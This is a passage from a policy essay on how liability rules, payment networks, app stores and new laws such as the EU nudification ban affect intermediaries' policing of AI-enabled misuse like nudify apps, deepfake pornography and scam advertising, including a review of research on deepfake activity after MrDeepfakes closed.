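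Political risk may have protected X in January 2026, and it has grown since. In March, the FTC (2026) warned Visa that refusing customers because of their political or religious views, or helping other financial institutions to do so, could lead to an investigation. The FTC announced that PayPal, Stripe and Mastercard also received letters. A nudify site would have difficulty presenting its product as a political view, but the letter to Visa also quotes the 2025 debanking order, whose phrase "lawful business activities" could cover adult games. In the second section's formula, this risk is part of *f*, the cost of refusing customers.

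The moral beliefs of founders and staff are the best available explanation for Anthropic's ban on the French agency, and perhaps for why administrators deleted phishing pages when they recognised a crime. These beliefs may also explain some of the difference in how Google and Meta check advertisers. This explanation is the hardest of these to test, because outsiders usually infer people's beliefs from the same behaviour they want to explain.

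### Is reputation a form of exposure?

A company that loses customers after a scandal loses money, so in principle its reputation is part of its exposure. But nobody outside the company can say beforehand how much money is at stake.

In the second section's example, policing begins at an exposure of $5, so an app store with a legal exposure of $1 should block nothing. If it blocks 30% of the misuse, a defender of the hypothesis can say that it must also have feared a $10 loss of reputation. If it blocks nothing, the defender can say that the feared loss was $4 or less, not enough to take it past $5. The hypothesis fits either result only because the defender works out the size of the feared loss after seeing the result, so it hasn't predicted anything.

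The same reasoning would let the hypothesis account for all four misses in the table. Mastercard feared for its brand, Google feared losing users' trust, and Anthropic feared a scandal. Guilt, staff resignations and an angry president could also be called costs. But if every motive counts as a cost, the hypothesis means only that companies do whatever they find least unpleasant, and no case could contradict it.

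Reputational damage can count as exposure if someone estimates it in advance, for example from the sales that similar companies lost after earlier scandals. We can also test separately whether a company that fears publicity responds faster to people who can create it. Researchers could report comparable apps to a store in identical words, sending a randomly chosen half of the reports from a newsroom's address and the rest from a private one. A much faster response to the newsroom would point to publicity, while equal treatment would suggest that the store cares about the information itself.

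### Weak points in the evidence

Journalists and campaigners found most of these cases, and they look for misuse that a company has failed to stop. An app store that quietly rejects every nudify app for a year gives them nothing to report. Companies that police well despite low exposure are therefore probably under-represented, which makes exposure look like a better predictor than it is.

Removals are also a poor measure of effort, since they leave out whatever a company stopped in advance, and they are hard to count. 404 Media reported that a *PC Gamer* journalist counted 456 removals and retirements on a site that tracks Steam. But that total included most of the offending games twice, as well as demos, add-ons and unrelated games.

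Revenue estimates are almost as rough. For the nudify apps found in April, IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports more than $122 million in lifetime revenue from 483 million downloads. The April apps had slightly more revenue than the January apps but nearly a third fewer downloads, mainly because the researchers had found a different set of apps.

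Enforcement also changes exposure, which can reverse the apparent relationship between them. Suppose a careful bank drops fraudulent shops within a day and pays $10,000 a year in chargebacks, while a careless one lets them run and pays $1 million. A researcher comparing the two would find lower losses at the bank that made more effort, and might conclude that exposure makes banks enforce less. Searching for misuse can also create legal risk, as economists feared it would under Europe's e-Commerce Directive. A test therefore needs exposure to change for a reason the company doesn't control, such as a new law.

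### A better test

A good test would compare two similar kinds of misuse before and after a law makes intermediaries pay for only one of them. The European Union's planned Payment Services Regulation should make this possible, probably in late 2028. It can make platforms pay when a reported advertisement features a scammer posing as a bank, but probably not when it features a deepfake of a famous investor. The same platforms sell both kinds of advertisement and can use much the same technology to find them.

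Researchers could report a sample of fake-bank and fake-investor advertisements to the platform each week, using the same words for both. They could start at least a year before liability takes effect, since companies prepare early. Suppose the time that advertisements stay up after a report falls from 60 hours to 20 for fake banks, where the platform could be liable, and from 60 hours to 45 for fake investors, where it couldn't. Removal became 40 hours faster for the first kind and 15 hours faster for the second, so the best estimate of liability's effect is 25 hours, assuming both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If both became 40 hours faster, better technology or a general change of policy would be a more likely cause than liability.

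Taking the same measurements in Britain, where the European rule won't apply, would help to check that assumption and show whether scammers had moved there, just as they moved elsewhere when Meta began checking advertisers in Taiwan. Researchers could also compare firms within Australia, because its scam duties bind only the industries that the government designates. If social networks came under the duties before marketplaces did, researchers could report the same fake shops to both.

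X is the only platform with a published experiment from before the Take It Down Act's deadline. Repeating that experiment through the Act's procedure would be difficult, because a removal request must come from, or on behalf of, an identifiable person who believes in good faith that she did not consent, and no such person exists when the woman in the image was invented by AI. Helplines that file requests for real victims could instead record when they sent each request and when the image disappeared.

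The largest public source of data is the European Union's database of moderation decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must send the European Commission a record each time they remove or restrict something a user posted. These platforms include Apple's and Google's app stores, Amazon, X and Meta's social networks. Each record gives the type of violation, the dates of the content and the decision, and whether the platform acted on a notice or found the material itself. Researchers can therefore compare how long different kinds of material stayed up and how much of it platforms found on their own.

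The database omits content that platforms decided to keep, and it doesn't record when complaints arrived. Platforms also choose the category for each decision, so a deepfake nude may be listed as ordinary pornography. Their separate transparency reports partly make up for these omissions by giving the number of notices they received about illegal content and the median time they took to act. Payment companies and most cloud hosts and AI model providers don't have to contribute to the database, so a researcher studying them would need confidential records, such as Mastercard's files on the merchants it has investigated and the fines it imposed on their banks.

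## Which gaps are left for regulators, and which rules could fill them?

In the scored cases, large exposure almost always came with strong enforcement. Regulators should therefore look for gaps where exposure is small or where something outweighs it. Five conditions create such gaps.

| Condition | Misuse | Why the intermediary has little reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| The victim is not a customer | Nudify subscriptions sold through an app store | The woman in the picture has no payment to dispute and no business to take elsewhere |
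| The harm is too scattered to sue over | Dating apps whose "members" are AI characters | Each user loses only a small sum |
| The abuser pays well | Scam advertisements with borrowed faces | The advertising income exceeds the expected fines |
| The abuse runs through a large business customer | Sexualised images made with Grok on X | A payment company would lose more by dropping X than it would probably pay in fines |
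| The firm is far from the harm | Hosting and log-in services for nudify websites | The firm never sees the pictures, and the victim doesn't know it is involved |

Small losses spread across many people rarely reach a court. Suppose each of the 25,000 users of the dating apps that used Claude lost $40. The losses would total $1 million, but no lawyer would take a case over $40. For harms like this, Spier and Van Loo suggest class actions or, ideally, enforcement by a public agency.

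One misuse can fall into several gaps at once. A woman in a nudified photograph isn't a customer of any company in the chain, and if a new law let her sue the company hosting the site, she would first have to find out which company that was.

### Which companies American law reaches

Researchers have checked the law against the whole chain of companies for only one kind of misuse, intimate deepfakes. Ding and colleagues compared the Take It Down Act and 63 laws from 44 states with their eleven categories of technology, and later added a Minnesota law that passed in May 2026.

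| Technology | Laws that reach it |
|---|---|
| Platforms where the images circulate | Take It Down Act, California, New York |
| AI models, and the apps and websites built on them | Arkansas, Tennessee, Texas; Minnesota for apps and websites only |
| Training datasets | None |
| Forums where users help one another, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | None |
| Sites that host code and models; cloud, domain-name and log-in services | None |
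| Payment processors | None |

Eight of the eleven categories have no law aimed at them. General laws may still apply, as San Francisco's city attorney argues they do in the case of the app stores. A court could also read some of these statutes more broadly than Ding and colleagues did.

The few laws that target technology differ widely. California requires social media platforms to give victims a way to report images, while New York lets a victim ask a court to order a website to delete them. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess, produce or distribute tools designed to create the prohibited material. Arkansas's law depends on whether someone has used an image generator to make a deepfake, so a nudify app that nobody has used yet could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. Texas punishes individuals who create the images, and its law contains an exemption for providers of publicly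 accessible AI software. Minnesota forbids the owner of an app or website to let anyone use it to nudify a picture.

Search engines may be the easiest place to fill a gap, because people looking for these services type in what they want. Ding and colleagues cite 6,000 Google searches that the researcher Genevieve Oh ran on 100 public figures. When Oh searched for a name plus "deepfake", a deepfake pornography site appeared on the first page 99.69% of the time. In 2025, 47 attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to add warnings and steer users away from such results, but no law in the survey requires search engines to do so.

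Much of what people need to make these images is also free, so payment companies can't cut off access to it. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments on the anonymous forum 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. 4chan users shared 156 add-on files for imitating 141 female celebrities, along with guides and advice. Reddit users posted links to 54 commercial nudify apps. Users who taught others to make the images were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making them. Many members knew about the new laws and were unconcerned.

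### How each kind of rule changes the calculation

The worked example in the second section can show what different rules would do. The intermediary there blocks nothing when the fee it keeps (*r*) is $3, its loss from false alarms (*f*) is $2, its detection cost (*k*) is $20, and its exposure (*L*) is $1 for a misuse that does $20 of harm.

| Rule | What changes | Share of misuse blocked |
|---|---|---|
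| Damages that every victim collects | *L* rises to $20 | 75% |
| Surrender of the fee alone | *r* falls to zero | 0 |
| Damages plus surrender of the fee | *L* rises to $20 and *r* falls to zero | 90% |
| Damages only after notice, if victims report one misuse in ten | *L* rises to $20 for reported misuse only | About 10% |
| Customer verification alone | *k* falls to, say, $10 | 0 |
| Customer verification plus damages | *k* falls to $10 and *L* rises to $20 | 100% |
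| Compulsory reporting alone | Nothing directly | 0 |
| Ban on the tool | *f* falls to zero, since no customer is lawful | 0, unless the ban also raises *L* above $3 |

Damages are the strongest single rule in the example, but only because every victim collects. When some victims don't, Spier and Van Loo would multiply the award to make up for them. They discuss GirlsDoPorn, a studio that tricked women into making pornographic videos and sent links to their families and employers. Twenty-two women won $12.8 million from the studio, of which $8.5 million was compensation, but there may have been as many as 400 victims. If their injuries were similar, compensating all 400 would have taken about $155 million. Spier and Van Loo argue that Pornhub, which left the videos up after many victims complained, should have been liable for what the studio couldn't pay. The extra money could go into a fund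 for victims who have not come forward.

An intermediary that must surrender its fee no longer profits from tolerating misuse, but it still has no reason to spend money on preventing it. It also has little reason to drop honest customers as a precaution, because handing back the fee leaves it no worse off than refusing the sale. This rule would matter most for scam advertising, where the revenue is large and the fines have been small.

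A duty to act on notice is only as effective as the reporting it relies on. It suits a fake advertisement that thousands of people see, especially if a bank is looking for it, but does little about a picture that a man makes on his phone and shows to three colleagues.

Checks on the identity of merchants, advertisers or cloud customers make misuse easier to detect and abusers easier to sue. In the example, identity checks alone achieve nothing, because an intermediary that loses nothing from misuse has no reason to look for it. The checks also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a woman who runs a support site for victims of domestic violence.

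Compulsory reports change an intermediary's incentives only if someone acts on them. British banks barely responded when their regulator published fraud figures. The police and other companies can still use reports to work out where to look. Medeiros and colleagues note that in 2025 an American clearing house received over 30,000 reports of people trying to generate child sexual abuse material. Nobody has a comparable count for fake nudes of adults, which providers don't have to report.

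### Bans on nudify tools

The European Union has gone furthest in banning the tool itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to prohibit nudification apps. The ban took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission had not proposed it. National governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament included a similar ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The same regulation postponed many of the AI Act's safeguards for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, as the digital-rights network EDRi points out in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026).

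The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that it applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to generate such material, as with a nudify app, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A general image generator such as Grok would fall under the second test.

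That second test is a negligence rule with a large penalty. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million, so it should comply if it thinks regulators will act. The model implies that such companies will do whatever regulators come to accept as "reasonable and adequate" and not much more. The ban may not cover pictures that put a woman in a bikini, as many of the Grok images did.

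A nudify site with no money and a shell company in Belize has much less to fear from a fine. On 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in the European Union. That was too soon to judge enforcement, but the regulation had been public since July, and the threat of a fine had evidently not persuaded the operators of those nine sites to leave.

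The ban applies to companies that put these systems on the market or into service and to those that use them. It doesn't target hosts, app stores or payment companies, but it could still affect them. An acquirer facing a Mastercard fine can no longer argue that selling a nudify subscription in Europe is lawful. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that learns it is storing illegal material can lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act promptly. If European regulators sent card networks and hosts a list of the nine sites, it would matter less that an operator is judgment-proof, because the companies receiving the list can pay.

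Two other limits are harder to overcome. The AI Act's duties don't apply to people who use a system for purely personal purposes, so only national criminal law applies to a man who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a colleague. It is also unclear whether an add-on file that makes a model imitate a particular actress counts as an AI system.

Britain has relied on criminal law. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to make one. Medeiros and colleagues object that laws against generating the images don't deter the people who distribute the tools. In December 2025 the British government announced a separate offence of creating or supplying nudify tools, which would address that objection for suppliers the police can reach.

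### New routes to damages

The EU's revised product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They extend strict liability to software, including AI systems, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage. An online marketplace can be liable if it appears to be the seller, or if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU when the injured person asks.

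These rules leave most of the gaps open. They compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss, so they won't help someone who sent their savings to a fake investment fund. They cover psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and a violation of privacy isn't enough. They also exclude the information in an e-book, so the buyer of a dangerous AI-written mushroom guide would have no claim under them. The Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

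In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let people sue AI developers over unsafe designs much as they sue manufacturers. It targets AI companies, so it would do little about app stores or payment firms. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of intimate deepfakes claim $150,000 or more from the people who make or share them. Many of those people can't pay that much, and the bill leaves platforms' Section 230 protection in place. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins.

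### The case against liability

Opponents of liability worry first about honest users. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million customers are abusers, and its detection system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The system flags 900 abusers and 9,990 honest customers. If the company must pay heavily for each abuser it keeps and nothing for each honest customer it drops, it may well close all 10,890 accounts. Spier and Van Loo acknowledge that something like this happened after Congress made platforms liable in 2018 for facilitating sex trafficking. Some platforms removed all related sexual content, legal or not, and critics said that sex workers had to look for clients in more dangerous places.

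Lawsuits are expensive even when the platform wins. *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, a white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics, describes the fear that lawsuits could bring "death by ten thousand duck-bites". A platform that judges 99.9% of 10 million daily posts correctly still makes 10,000 mistakes a day. If one mistake in 1,000 led to a lawsuit and each cost $20,000 to get dismissed, the platform would spend $73 million a year on cases it won. A large company could absorb that cost, but a start-up might fail or never find investors, which would leave the large company with less competition. Section 230 now ends most such cases early.

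Liability also gives private companies the power to decide what is lawful. A payment company can end a shop's business with an email, without having to hear both sides or give reasons as a court does. Steam and Itch.io removed legal games under pressure from payment companies, and there were few other card networks they could use. Free-expression groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have similar objections to the Take It Down Act, arguing that its 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check a complaint and pushes platforms towards automated filters. A government could also suppress a book it can't constitutionally ban by threatening the companies that host, index and sell it.

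Spier and Van Loo also raise an economic objection, drawn from Spier's earlier work with Bruce Hay on guns. If manufacturers had to pay for shootings, the price of guns would rise, and hunters might stop buying before criminals did. The same could happen with an image editor that costs $4 a week, if honest users would pay up to $5 and abusers up to $10. If liability adds $2 to the price, the honest users leave. The remaining customers do more harm on average, so the price rises again, and the product may disappear. This objection is weaker when the company can recognise and refuse abusers.

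Spier and Van Loo answer most of these objections by redesigning liability instead of abandoning it. Besides a negligence rule and lower damages for material that benefits the public, they suggest that courts require less policing of election speech than of sexual images. For pornography, liability could begin only when someone in the video complains. A platform might also have to give users notice and a chance to appeal before removing them. Appeals would help Itch.io's developers more than a damages rule would, because they complain that nobody heard them.

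The evidence on how liability affects innovation is mixed but fairly reassuring. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that manufacturers spent more on research as liability rose from low to moderate levels, and less when it was very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that American limits on damages for pain and suffering were associated with fewer new medical device patents, perhaps because doctors buy safer devices when they fear lawsuits. Neither study covers platforms, which can respond to liability by deleting users' material instead of innovating.

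I find one of their answers less convincing on its face: the claim about small firms.

A study of hazardous industries found that rising liability increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. Small firms may have multiplied because a company with few assets has little to lose in court, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem.

Despite its list of objections, ICLE's white paper also proposes a reform that would require platforms to take reasonable care against users' illegal conduct, with a narrower rule for defamation. A government agency would convene a body of companies and other interested groups to certify moderation standards. A platform that followed them could get most lawsuits dismissed early unless the victim had specific evidence that it had not complied. This would greatly reduce the cost of groundless lawsuits. But many platforms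 would do no more than the certified standards required, so it would matter a great deal who wrote them.

The objections are much stronger for political posts, where lawful and unlawful material can look alike, than for a service that advertises its ability to undress women and has hardly any lawful customers.

### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

Even a well-designed rule may achieve little if abusers can go elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines this possibility after two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it almost certain to become law. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes closed after losing a service provider. The study treats the two events as one because they were too close together to separate their effects.

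It follows three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025: 4chan and two pornography forums that the researchers call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Comparing the number of posts before and after the two events would mislead, because a whole site may have been growing. The researchers needed to estimate what would have happened to the deepfake sections without the events.

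The study used synthetic control, which compares each deepfake section with a weighted mix of the site's other pornography sections, chosen to closely match its weekly activity before the events. Suppose the best match is 60% of one section and 40% of another, and all three had 100 posts a week before the events. If the first comparison section then rises to 120 and the second falls to 95, the mix predicts 110 posts for the deepfake section (72 plus 38). If the deepfake section has 150, the estimated effect is 40 extra posts a week.

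To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had targeted that section. Chance is a less likely explanation if the deepfake section departs further from its prediction than any other section does, relative to how well each prediction fitted before the events.

| Section | Average weekly gap | Rank among the sections tested |
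|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | 111 more new contributors | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more posts | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 11 more new contributors | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more posts | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer posts | 8th of 48 |

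Activity did not collapse. The changes in Website B's "fakes" and "celebrities" sections are small enough to be chance, and the other sections grew. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86.1% asked for deepfakes, often of girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

It is less certain that the two events caused the growth. Website A's growth began in mid-March, before either event and around the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was also offline for 11 days in April. With only ten sections to compare, even a first-place ranking could arise by chance one time in ten. Website B's users choose their own labels and may have changed how they used them. The method also can't rule out that the growth came from a better image generator released that spring, which would have increased activity only in the deepfake sections.

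The increase also seems too large to be explained only by users moving from one site to another. MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 130 posts a week over about seven years (48,734 in total). Its recent rate was probably higher, but Website A alone gained 737 a week. Demand was probably growing anyway, and the closure did not stop it.

The study doesn't test the Take It Down Act's removal duty, which began a year later. That duty may have little effect on Website A anyway, because the site appears to ignore all removal requests and its registration records point to Belize.

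Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point to earlier cases with the same result. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. After Congress passed the sex-trafficking law that year and two large sites for sex advertisements closed, advertising on offshore sites rose significantly within months.

How well a rule works depends mainly on how many substitutes an abuser has. A rule that binds all the large hosts, or the two main card networks, leaves a site with slower, more expensive or less convenient choices. If the rule binds only one host, the site just moves to another, as Kraakman's test suggests. Neither a payment rule nor a ban on commercial nudify apps would stop people from exchanging pictures for free on 4chan. To stop that, the law would have to reach the people who make the images, or the search engines and forums that lead newcomers to them.
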